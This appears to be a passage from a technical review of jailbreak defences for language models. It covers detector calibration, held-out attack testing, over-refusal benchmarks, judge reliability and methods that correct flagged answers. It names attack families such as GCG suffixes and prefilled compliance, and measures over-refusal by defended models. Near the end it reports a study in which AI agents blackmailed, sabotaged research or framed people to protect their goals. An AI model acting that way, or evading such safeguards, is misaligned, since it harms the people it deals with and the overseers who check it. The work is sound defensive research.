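A detector that runs throughout an answer has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the chance is 0.0001 at each token and the tokens are independent, both of which are assumptions for illustration. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

To keep the chance of a false alarm at 0.1% for the whole answer, the chance per token would have to be about one in a million. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context and false alarms tend to cluster, so the true figure for the answer would usually be lower than 9.5%, which assumes independent tokens. It could not exceed 10%, the sum of the 1,000 separate chances.

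A detector can wrongly flag far more long prompts than short ones. One of Kramár and colleagues' probes, which adds up the highest token scores from 20 heads, flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of long ones averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

Smoothing the scores helps, but the defender should still set the threshold using whole exchanges. The defender runs the detector over each harmless exchange, records the highest score, and chooses a threshold that few of these maximums exceed. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) uses a similar rule for streams of prompts, choosing the lowest threshold that keeps the share of known streams raising an alarm within preset limits. The calibration exchanges also need to be as long as those the service handles.

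### Testing on unfamiliar attacks

Once the threshold is fixed, the defender should test the detector on attack families and datasets that were not used to train it, choose its reference prompts or set its threshold. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes using 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. With ordinary cross-validation, in which prompts from the same dataset appear in both training and testing, the AUC on Llama-3.1-8B was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time.

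Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. A separate classifier identified the dataset from hidden-state features with 96.6% accuracy. Datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt also showed a gap, so dataset recognition was not the only cause. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found a similar fall, from 0.998 to 0.918, with 29 datasets. Accuracy depended more on which dataset was held out of training than on the design of the probe.

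Test scores can also be misleading when test prompts share templates with training prompts. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier scored 100% on a random split of the data but 75.5% when the test set mostly contained attack types missing from training. In the random split, 70% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt.

Holding out attack families can also change which detector scores higher. Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that their entropy detector lost its advantage over windowed perplexity when they set the threshold without data from the attack family used for testing. It averaged an F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best perplexity filters. These scores are lower than in the main test partly because each held-out test contained fewer attacks, but that affects both detectors.

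The test should include both fluent jailbreaks and machine-optimised suffixes, with separate results for each attack family. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, windowed perplexity caught every prompt from one suffix family on three of the four models at a target false positive rate of 1%. On those models, it caught an average of only 12% to 17% across all twelve families. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics also caught every prompt from that suffix family on Mistral at a target false positive rate of 5%, but only 11% of AutoDAN's readable prompts.

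Some of these results depend on chance. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the detector's reference prompts but kept the test prompts fixed, detection of the suffix family on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also ran the released code with 50 random seeds, which control its random choices. The seed supplied with the code gave the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. A defender should therefore repeat the test with several sets of reference prompts and report the spread of results.

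Attacks spread over several turns need their own test set. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected missed 8.6% of short attacks but 26% of multi-turn ones. Tests must also include attackers who know the defence, because results on a fixed set of attacks do not show how easily such an attacker could evade the detector.

### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Ordinary instructions rarely mention weapons, crime or killing, so they are a poor test of over-refusal. XSTest's safe prompts are written to test for it, but *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) notes that they may be getting easier for the strongest models. Newer alternatives include OKTest, which has 300 harmless test prompts, and the larger OR-Bench. OR-Bench also has a separate set of 600 toxic prompts, which help identify models that score well only because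 they accept everything.

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* shows how much harmless prompts from OR-Bench can change the results. It set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary instructions and then tested it on these prompts. The detectors included SelfDefend, which uses a language model to examine the request, and HSF, a small classifier that reads the last layer's hidden states.

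| Detector | GCG attacks caught | Ordinary prompts flagged | OR-Bench prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| Gradient Cuff | 90% | 5% | 12% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 4% | 9% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |

Adding OR-Bench prompts to the training data as harmless examples helped some detectors more than others. SelfDefend's false positive rate on OR-Bench fell from 55% to 26% with no loss of detection. SaP, which learns a safe region of hidden-state space, already had few false alarms, and its detection rate fell from 73% to 41%.

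Standard benchmarks can miss the same problem in defences that don't use a detector. Hazimeh and colleagues found that a model using either Self-Reminder or RPO refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions, but the defences raised its refusal rate on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points respectively.

A low over-refusal rate also means little without the results on unsafe prompts and the number of prompts in each group. *IndicGuard* (2026), which presents a safety model for Indian languages, reports no over-refusal on XSTest, 58.57% accuracy on the unsafe prompts, 58.67% overall accuracy and a 58.44% refusal rate. XSTest has 450 prompts, and these four figures are consistent only if the evaluation counted 449 of them as unsafe and one as safe. If so, the model refused 263 prompts. Since only 200 of XSTest's prompts are unsafe, the model refused at least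 63 of the 250 safe ones, or about a quarter.

### Code, other languages and long inputs

A detector can pass a test on short English chat and still fail on much of what people send to a model. In *SelfGrader*'s tests, Gradient Cuff wrongly flagged programming tasks about twice as often as ordinary instructions, so a test without code would have understated its false-alarm rate.

Detectors can miss attacks in other languages as well as raise false alarms. On harmful requests in Zulu, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics had an AUC of 0.90 on Llama-2, but at a target false positive rate of 5% it caught only 3.4% of them, compared with 75% on Llama-3. The defender needs both harmful and harmless prompts in each language the service supports, because a detector could otherwise appear to detect attacks when it is only detecting the language.

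Detectors also need separate tests on long harmful prompts and long harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues' ordinary attention probe missed most long attacks but flagged no long harmless prompts, so anyone who measured only its false positive rate would have thought it ideal.

### Fair comparisons

Every test should include the undefended model, because it already refuses some attacks and some harmless prompts. TrajGuard's reported detection rate, for example, included attacks that the models refused without the detector. The results should show how many more attacks the detector stops and how many more harmless prompts it blocks.

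Comparison with an unguarded model also shows whether a successful jailbreak produces a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% without an attack to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. An attack that evades the detector may therefore produce much less useful answers than the unguarded model would. To account for this, Anthropic's red-teaming compared the detail in each answer with the detail in an unguarded model's answer.

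Comparisons between detectors should use the same false positive rate on the same harmless prompts, because a small difference in the rate can decide the result. On Llama-2, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics caught 11% of the attacks in one suffix family at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, and for that family it was 0.94, so a defender could not have told from it that the detector would miss nearly all of these attacks at the 5.4% rate.

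### Checking the judge against people

When a test measures harmful answers instead of flagged prompts, an automated judge usually decides which answers are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 answers. In the table, precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge caught. The last column is calculated from these rates and the number of harmful answers.

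| Judge | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A defence could appear to reduce the attack success rate from 53% to 3% when only the judge has changed. The three general-purpose models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so stronger judges may do better. Gao suggests multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false positives but not for harmful outputs the judge missed, so a fuller correction also divides by recall.

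Both rates have to come from similar attacks and models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had scored as harmful. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, although its text gives 22% as the share that were harmless. The labelers counted an answer as harmful even if the model tried to comply but got the facts wrong, so strictness about technical accuracy doesn't explain the low count.

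Attacks that try many times are especially likely to benefit from a judge's mistakes. The paper's best-of-N attack used up to 10,000 attempts per request. If a judge wrongly labelled 0.01% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success in 10,000 attempts would be 63%.

People should therefore label a random sample of answers from each combination of attack, model and defence. The sample should include answers the judge rated safe, because labelling only those it rated harmful would show its false alarms but not the harmful answers it missed.

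## Correcting the answer after a flag

Once a detector has flagged an answer, the system can discard it or try to repair it. Some repairs only rewind the text and let the model write it again. Others change the model's token probabilities, its hidden states or the embeddings of the prompt, and so need more access to the model. Several of these methods alter every answer, flagged or not, which can make answers to harmless requests much worse.

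### A fixed refusal

The simplest correction replaces the flagged answer with a stock refusal. This works with any method of flagging, needs no access to the model's internals and takes almost no computation. It also removes all the harmful text, provided the user hasn't already seen it. A more elaborate method can't be safer on the same flags, so it is worth using only if it gives the user something better than a refusal. That matters most when the flag is a mistake or only part of the request is harmful.

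A user who gets a stock message also doesn't learn what went wrong. *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to sort the refusals of four open models by whether they gave reasons and suggestions. Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B explained about 95% of their refusals, but Llama-3.1-8B and Yi-1.5-9B explained only a third. An explanation can help a user with a harmless purpose rephrase the question, but it can also help an attacker.

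### Rewinding and trying again

RAIN rewinds throughout its search, whether or not the model has written anything harmful, while CARE, by Hu and colleagues, rewinds only when an outside guard model flags the text. CARE holds the latest tokens, 40 in the main tests, in a buffer that the user can't see yet. After every 20 new tokens, the guard model checks the user's question and the whole answer so far. If it classifies the text as unsafe, CARE deletes the buffered tokens, restores the model's internal state from before them and generates replacements, up to five times.

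Refilling the buffer by sampling again helped little. On BeaverTails, a safety benchmark, resampling reduced the share of prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered harmfully from 12.3% with no intervention to 10.1%. The context before the buffer stays the same, so the model is likely to produce a similar continuation.

CARE therefore changes the context. The program gives the model the question and its partial answer, then prompts it to write a short self-criticism that starts with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". This criticism fills the new buffer, so the user sees the answer break off into an apology. The table compares four ways of refilling the buffer. Quality is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o judged the answer better than one of its own. The wait includes the first 40 tokens and another 40 for each rewind.

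| New buffer | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary resampling | 10.1% | 58.3% | 66 tokens |
| First words of the apology, then resampling | 6.1% | 55.2% | 54 tokens |
| Self-criticism, no fixed opening | 5.8% | 54.7% | 58 tokens |
| Self-criticism with the fixed opening | 4.5% | 56.0% | 57 tokens |

Writing the first words of an apology into the buffer achieved nearly three quarters of the full method's improvement over resampling, so much of the benefit seems to come from the opening words, and less from the model's analysis of its mistake.

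Hu and colleagues found that a longer buffer helped more than extra attempts. With more attempts, the harmful rate levelled off at about 4.5%, while longer buffers lowered it to about 1% with an average wait of 120 tokens. That result needs some caution because, with the stated limits of one retry and a 60-token buffer, the average wait can reach 120 tokens only if the program rewinds every answer, including the harmless ones.

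In *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025) present SafeNudge, which uses a small neural network trained to classify an unfinished answer as safe or unsafe from the target model's last-layer hidden state at the newest token. After a flag, SafeNudge inserts a sentence the user doesn't see, which begins "Sorry, I was going to generate an unsafe response". It then repeats the last few visible tokens so that the model continues the answer smoothly from where it stopped. SafeNudge does this at most once per answer and deletes nothing, so any harmful text before the flag remains.

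After a nudge, the model can give an answer that is more useful than a stock refusal. In one example, a user asked for a website promoting conspiracy theories, and the nudged model designed a site that listed well-known theories together with the evidence against them.

Fonseca and colleagues imitated a successful jailbreak by forcing Llama-3.1-8B to begin its answers to 260 AdvBench requests with words such as "Sure, here is a". Llama Guard classified 55.4% of the answers as unsafe without SafeNudge and 25.0% with it. This is a drop of 30.4 percentage points, or 55%, though the paper calls it a 30% reduction. On an uncensored version of the same model, the rate fell only from 82.7% to 72.3%. The nudge seems to work mainly by restoring behaviour the model learned in safety training.

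Fonseca and colleagues also tried using the same kind of classifier to rule out individual tokens that would make the answer unsafe. This left 45.4% of the answers unsafe. It took 0.685 seconds per token because the program had to test many candidates at every step. SafeNudge took 0.295 seconds per token, 32% more than the unprotected model's 0.223. All of these times are slow compared with the TERM tests, where the same model took about 0.02 seconds per token. The overhead might therefore be quite different on an efficient server. SafeNudge also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 0.61 to 0.55.

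The simulated attack is a fairly easy case for the detector because the detector's training data included answers to other AdvBench requests, and the test had no ciphers, role-plays or other disguises.

### Changing which token comes next

Instead of rewriting text, a program can change the probabilities from which the model picks each token. SafeDecoding, which Zhangchen Xu and colleagues published in 2024, compares the target's probabilities with those of a copy tuned for safety and favours the tokens that the copy prefers. It has no trigger and runs on every request. In its basic form, such a contrast is

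p′(x) = p(x) + α · (p_safe(x) − p(x))

where p(x) is the target's probability for token x, p_safe(x) is the copy's, and α sets the strength. With α = 1, the result is simply the copy's distribution, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the two models.

Suppose that after a jailbreak the target gives "Sure" a probability of 70% and "Sorry" 30%, while the copy gives each 50%. With α = 2, "Sure" falls to 0.7 + 2 × (−0.2) = 30% and "Sorry" rises to 70%. The combined system will probably refuse, even though the copy gave both words equal probability. Exaggerating the difference in this way can also make the system refuse harmless requests. If a user asks how to kill a computer process, and the target gives "Sure" 90% while the more cautious copy gives it 70%, the combined system has an even chance of refusing.

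SafeDecoding can make models refuse many harmless prompts. Tan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation*, tested it against four kinds of attack on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time. But the protected models refused 62% and 82% of the harmless XSTest prompts, respectively, and every harmless prompt from OR-Bench. In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2 refused 80% of harmless XSTest prompts with SafeDecoding and 18% without a defence.

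Hu and colleagues showed that much of this damage comes from intervening on every token. They used a different contrast, which subtracts α times an uncensored model's raw token scores from the target model's. Applied to every token with α = 1, it reduced the harmful rate on BeaverTails to 6.6%, but the answers won almost no comparisons with GPT-4o's. The answers were poor because, where the two models agree, the subtraction leaves every token with a score of zero, so the next token is random. When CARE applied the same contrast only after a flag, the harmful rate was 4.6% and the answers won 49.6% of comparisons.

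#### SEAT's accumulated risk

SEAT, the method that Tan and colleagues propose, writes several answers in parallel, four by default, and refuses only if all of them look dangerous. At each step, an external reward model with one billion parameters gives each likely next token v a safety score s(v) between 0 and 1. The program combines these scores with the target's own probabilities and keeps a running average for each answer:

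U = Σ p(v) · (1 − s(v))

Rₜ = ρ · Rₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) · U

U is the risk at the current step, and R accumulates it with the same formula as TERM's running score. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.7 and a safety score of 0.1, while "Sorry" has a probability of 0.3 and a safety score of 0.9. Then U is 0.7 × (1 − 0.1) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.66. If ρ is 0.8, this step raises R from 0 to only 0.13. A single alarming word, such as "kill" in a question about computers, therefore has little effect.

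The program turns R into a safety score that depends partly on how each answer compares with the others. It stops and refuses if all the scores fall below a threshold, and otherwise returns the safest answer. The comparison makes refusals rarer because at least one answer is always no riskier than the average. Without the comparison, Vicuna's wrong refusals on XSTest rose from 3% to 41%.

The trigger thus combines the target's own signal with an outside one, and the target's signal is useful. When Tan and colleagues calculated the risk without the target's probabilities, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 12% for GCG suffixes and from 6% to 26% for DeepInception, and wrong refusals also became more common.

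With the full version of SEAT, at most 8% of any kind of attack succeeded on Vicuna or Llama-2. The reported rates of wrong refusals on XSTest were 3% and 10%, far below those of the other methods, but the comparison may be unfair. The paper reports a 67% refusal rate on XSTest for Llama-2 with a perplexity filter. The filter should pass nearly all of these questions because they are fluent, so most of the refusals probably came from Llama-2 itself. The paper also leaves the refusal rate blank for a version of SEAT that never issues its own refusals, although the model could still have refused. This suggests that SEAT's figures count only the refusals it adds.

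SEAT took 29.2 seconds per query on a mix of mostly harmless prompts, compared with 23.3 for ordinary generation. It was slightly faster than ordinary generation on harmful prompts, presumably because it stopped many of those answers early.

#### What "almost surely safe" means

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), proves a guarantee for a method called InferenceGuard. The method gives each answer a safety budget, which was 10 in the experiments. An external cost model assigns a cost cₜ, never below zero, as the answer grows, and the program tracks the remaining budget:

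zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ

γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. If γ is 1, costs of 4 and then 7 take the budget from 10 to 6 and then to −1. Once the budget falls to zero or below, the answer receives an infinite penalty, and later harmless text can't restore the budget.

The theorem states that if the best possible rule for choosing tokens under this penalty has a finite expected cost, its answers stay within the budget with probability 1. This is because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

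The guarantee applies to the cost model's budget, not directly to harm. If the cost model gives dangerous instructions a low cost, they count as safe under the theorem. The finite-cost condition also assumes that the target can write an acceptable answer to the prompt.

A working system can't search every possible answer for the best rule either, so InferenceGuard samples several continuations, keeps the ones that score best and repeats the process. To score unfinished answers, it can use the cost model or a small network that predicts from the target's hidden states and raw token scores whether the answer will stay within the budget. On Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, only 91.04% of answers stayed within the budget, despite the theorem. On Beaver-7B, which had safety training, all did. These measurements came from the same cost model that defined the budget. Ji and colleagues left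 jailbreaks to future work.

### Steering and when to switch it on

SafeInfer changes hidden states on every request, without a trigger. Banerjee and colleagues first run the target on about 100 prompts, each containing ten harmful questions with safe answers. They average the outputs of selected attention heads over these prompts and add the averages together to get one vector v. During generation, the program adds half of this vector to the hidden state at the ninth layer:

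h′ = h + 0.5 · v

SafeInfer also contrasts the target with a copy fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions and harmful answers. For each token, it takes the higher of the two models' probabilities. It then rescales these values to add up to 1 and subtracts 99% of each from the target's probability for that token. Suppose the target gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, while the harmful copy gives them 95% and 5%. The higher values, 95% and 40%, rescale to about 70% and 30%. The subtraction leaves −0.10 for "Sure" and 0.11 for "Sorry", so the refusal scores higher.

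Banerjee and colleagues tested the two parts separately. The table shows the share of plainly worded harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered harmfully.

| Test set | No defence | Steering vector alone | Contrast alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

Most of the improvement comes from the contrast, and the steering vector alone did not improve results on TechHazardQA. On Mistral-7B, the two parts together lowered the harmful rate on that test set only from 72% to 48%. Against jailbreaks made from AdvBench requests, SafeInfer reduced the success rate of GCG on Llama-2 from 37% to 7% and that of PAIR from 52% to 2%.

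SafeInfer raised wrong refusals on XSTest only from 17.8% to 20.1%, although it is always on. This may be because the harmful copy differs from the target mainly on harmful questions. Where the two agree, the subtraction shrinks every probability by the same proportion, so their order doesn't change. A copy tuned to refuse, as in SafeDecoding, may also become more cautious about harmless questions that only sound dangerous.

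#### SafeSwitch: intervening only after a flag

SafeSwitch, the method from Han and colleagues, uses the target's hidden states to decide whether to intervene. One probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and another estimates the probability that the model will comply. The program multiplies them:

p_unsafe = p_harmful × p_comply

The program multiplies two probe outputs, the probability that the request is harmful and the probability that the model will comply, and intervenes if the product exceeds 0.5. For a request with a 0.9 probability of being harmful, a 0.2 probability of compliance gives 0.18, so the program leaves the model to refuse by itself. A 0.8 probability of compliance gives 0.72, so the program intervenes. The rule can miss cases where both probes are only moderately confident, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49.

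SafeSwitch first checks whether the request is harmful, before the answer starts, because that probe works best then. It checks whether the model is complying after three tokens, because the compliance probe works better once the model has written a few. Combining the two predictions this way gave an F1 above 90% on Llama-3.1-8B.

The intervention adds a trained set of weights, called a refusal head, to the last step of the model, which turns the final hidden state into token scores. It is not steering in the strict sense, because it does not change the hidden states. Han and colleagues trained these weights on refusals with explanations written by GPT-4, which raised the share of refusals that came with an explanation from 33% to 70% on Llama-3.1-8B.

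Han and colleagues also tested the refusal head with the switch always on, which shows what the trigger contributes. The table gives the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests that each model answered and its score on harmless prompts that look harmful (a higher score is better).

| Model | Harmful answered: no defence | Always on | Only after a flag | Harmless score: no defence | Always on | Only after a flag |
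| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 73.5 | 36.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6% | 2.8% | 11.1% | 70.5 | 40.5 | 61.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 71.8% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 74.0 | 30.0 | 54.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 80.9% | 0.8% | 7.6% | 79.0 | 2.0 | 55.5 |

A conditional intervention does less damage to harmless requests because it affects only the ones that the detector flags. Suppose an intervention spoils half of the harmless answers it touches, and the detector flags 2% of harmless requests. Running the intervention only after a flag spoils 1% of harmless answers, compared with 50% if it is always on. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the permanent refusal head lowered Ministral's score from 58.4 to 25.1. SafeSwitch left the score at 58.4, evidently because the probes flagged almost none of the questions.

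The protection is weaker for harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, because the probes flag more of them by mistake. Ministral still scored 23.5 points lower with SafeSwitch on the harmless prompts in the table. A conditional method also does nothing about harmful requests that its detector misses, which is why SafeSwitch let more harmful requests through than the permanent refusal head did.

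Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on instructions from SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM, the same two benchmarks they used to test safety, so the safety results in the table benefit from familiar data. When they trained it only on TrustLLM, Llama-3.1-8B answered 29.6% of harmful SORRY-Bench requests, up from 6.6% but still about half the rate without a defence.

A method can also vary the strength of its intervention instead of switching it on and off. AdaSteer steers hidden states by an amount that depends on the prompt, along directions derived from a small calibration set. TERM similarly adjusts the updates of one layer as its running score rises.

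### Adjusting the prompt's embeddings

In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias treat the harmfulness of the answer as a function of the prompt's embeddings and search for nearby embeddings that lead to a safer answer. The trigger is the outside score from OpenAI's Moderation API. The procedure has four steps:

1. Generate an answer of 128 tokens and send it to the API. If the highest category score is below 0.1, return the answer.
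2. Generate and score answers from several randomly altered copies of the embeddings, and estimate which direction increases harm. This is the same zeroth-order estimate as in Gradient Cuff, except that each token gets its own random change.
3. Move the original embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction. If their cosine similarity to the starting embeddings falls below a limit, pull them back to that limit.
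4. Generate and score a new answer, and repeat up to ten times.

If X stands for the embeddings and g for the estimated gradient, the update in the third step is

X ← X − η · g / ‖g‖

where η is the step size. Dividing by the length of g means that only its direction matters. The steps were so small that the closest word or word piece to each changed embedding was always the original one. The prompt would therefore read exactly the same if a program turned it back into text, although the model received different numbers and gave a different answer.

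The main test used 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The table shows how many led to an answer the API flagged. Rounds and delays are averages for prompts that needed at least one adjustment.

| Model | Flagged, no defence | Flagged, with the method | Rounds | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17 | 0 | 1.2 | 12.1 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 165 | 0 | 2.1 | 28.3 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 218 | 0 | 1.0 | 12.2 s |
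| Phi-3.5-mini | 126 | 0 | 1.8 | 12.4 s |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 | 59 | 5.7 | 21.1 s |

On Llama-3.1-8B, Saglam and Kalogerias tested three other defences. SmoothLLM left 122 flagged answers and AdaSteer left 85. RESTA, which adds random noise to several copies of the embeddings and takes a majority vote, left 199. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, AdaSteer left 22 flagged answers and RESTA left 25, both worse than the 17 with no defence, while the new method again left none.

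These comparisons favour the new method, because the same moderation score triggers the intervention, guides the search and measures the result. The search stops only when the score falls below 0.1 or the ten rounds run out, so any prompt for which it succeeds gets a low-scoring answer by construction. The other defences had no access to that score. The experiment shows that a low-scoring answer is usually very close in embedding space. Showing that these answers are harmless would require people or a different judge to assess them. The API has categories for areas such as violence, hate and illicit activity, but none for misinformation, for example.

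Replacing every answer that scored above 0.1 with a stock refusal would also have left no flagged answers. This would have worked on Gemma too, without the search. The embedding method therefore needs to produce more useful answers than a refusal, but the experiments didn't measure usefulness. On 210 harmless prompts with unusual wording, average moderation scores did not rise for any model. Saglam and Kalogerias take this as evidence that the method leaves safe answers intact, but moderation scores don't measure whether an answer is still correct or relevant.

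Saglam and Kalogerias also don't compare their search with making a random change and checking again. On Llama, the search worked almost as well with one random copy per round as with 32. They conclude that even a rough direction is good enough. Another possible explanation is that almost any small change brings back a refusal on this model, in which case the gradient estimate adds little. RESTA's poor result is some evidence against this, but RESTA takes a vote instead of retrying until the score is low.

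Saglam and Kalogerias argue that any harmful passage within the 128-token limit is enough to raise the score, but as in the TrajGuard tests, the limit hides any harm that appears later in an answer. A service could check longer answers, but every round would take longer because it generates a full answer for each altered copy.

The delays in the table apply only to prompts that enter the search. Saglam and Kalogerias say that only the 218 flagged prompts did so on Llama, in which case the average delay over all 2,000 prompts would be about 1.3 seconds. But the search starts at a score of 0.1, and the API flags answers only at higher scores, so more than 218 prompts may have entered it. On GPT-OSS-20B, the API flagged none of the answers to the 210 harmless prompts, yet the highest score fell from 0.27 to below 0.1, so the search must have run on some of them. Users whose prompts never enter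 the search also wait for the first 128 tokens and the API's reply before they see any text.

The paper's measurements suggest that generation causes most of the delay, although the paper names the moderation API's response time as the main bottleneck. Excluding API time reduces the delay on Llama only from 12.2 to 10.5 seconds, so generating the altered answers in one batch would probably save more time than using a faster moderation API. The defender also needs direct access to the input embeddings, which rules out models available only through an API.

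The search failed to clear 59 of Gemma's flags. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that Gemma's embeddings have too few dimensions to contain a safe direction nearby, or that its safety training is too weak for any nearby embeddings to produce a harmless answer. They conclude that the method amplifies a model's existing safety training but can't fully replace it.

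## Weighing test-time signals against safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights once and affects every later answer, whereas a test-time method leaves the weights alone and runs again on each request. Papers on test-time methods often treat this difference as an advantage. Xu and colleagues, for example, argue that safety training is costly to update, may not keep pace with new jailbreaks, and is hard to apply when a developer can reach the model only through an API. They are right about access, because a customer can't change weights that the provider keeps. They don't measure the other two problems, which depend on how much traffic a service handles and which test-time method it would use instead.

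### Cost

Fine-tuning has a large one-off cost and adds nothing to later answers. A detector usually costs little to set up but adds something to every request. If fine-tuning takes as much computation as F ordinary answers, and a detector adds the equivalent of c answers to each request, their costs are equal after

N = F / c

requests. Suppose F is 10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration. The table applies it to a service with one million requests a day.

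| Detector | Added cost per request, in answers | Requests until costs are equal | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten extra answers for every request | 10 | 1 million | 1 day |
| Ten extra answers for 1% of requests | 0.1 | 100 million | 100 days |
| 0.01% added to each answer | 0.0001 | 100 billion | about 274 years |

Gradient Cuff, with up to 110 answers per prompt, would use as much compute in a little over two hours as the fine-tuning takes in total. A probe belongs in the last row or below it, since a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model adds only about 0.001% to the computation. Setting up a probe also takes little compute on these assumptions. Anthropic's early probes used about 70,000 training prompts, and even if processing each prompt took as much compute as a full answer, the total would be 0.7% of the fine-tuning.

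Repeating the fine-tuning every month doesn't change the ranking. The service would handle about 30 million requests a month, so the ten-answer detector would use as much compute as generating 300 million answers, compared with 10 million for the fine-tuning and 3,000 for the 0.01% detector. Traffic matters more than how often the fine-tuning is repeated. At a small clinic with 500 requests a day, the ten-answer detector would take five and a half years to use as much compute as one round of fine-tuning, although users would still have to wait for the extra answers.

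Test-time methods use far less compute than training if they reuse computation the model already does, but often use more if they sample many answers. Most defenders use a model that has already had safety training, so they are deciding whether to add a detector, more training or both.

### Speed of update

A developer can change a threshold immediately and retrain a probe without affecting how the model answers. Fine-tuning can change any answer, so the developer must also check that the model hasn't become worse at mathematics or more likely to refuse harmless questions.

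Safety fine-tuning may be quicker than its critics suggest. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 that searched the literature, proposed training methods and data, and tested them. Each trial trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a data-centre chip. The agents worked on ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Their best methods significantly reduced these failures while largely preserving general ability, and the improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse than the agents' best methods.

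The half hour covers only one trial in the search, and a large commercial model would take longer to train and test. The agents also had public benchmarks for checking whether a fix worked. A newly posted jailbreak has no benchmark, so in the first hours a detector is probably still easier to update than the model.

Only detectors that can learn from new examples have that advantage. A defender can add a new role-play jailbreak to a probe's training set or to a store of reference prompts, but a perplexity filter has no such collection of examples.

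### Coverage of unfamiliar situations

Saglam and Kalogerias blame jailbreaks on the finite set of examples in safety training. Recent work at Anthropic supports part of that explanation, but it also shows that a model can learn more from examples than how to handle the situations they contain.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied agents in fictional dilemmas where they could protect their goals by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often versions of Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things after different kinds of further training.

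| Further training | Harmful choices |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also discusses its ethical reasons, about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data resembled the test least because it contained ordinary conversations in which the user, not the model, faced the dilemma. Training on it still worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size, and gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on close copies of the test did not improve behaviour on that audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude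 Opus 4.5.

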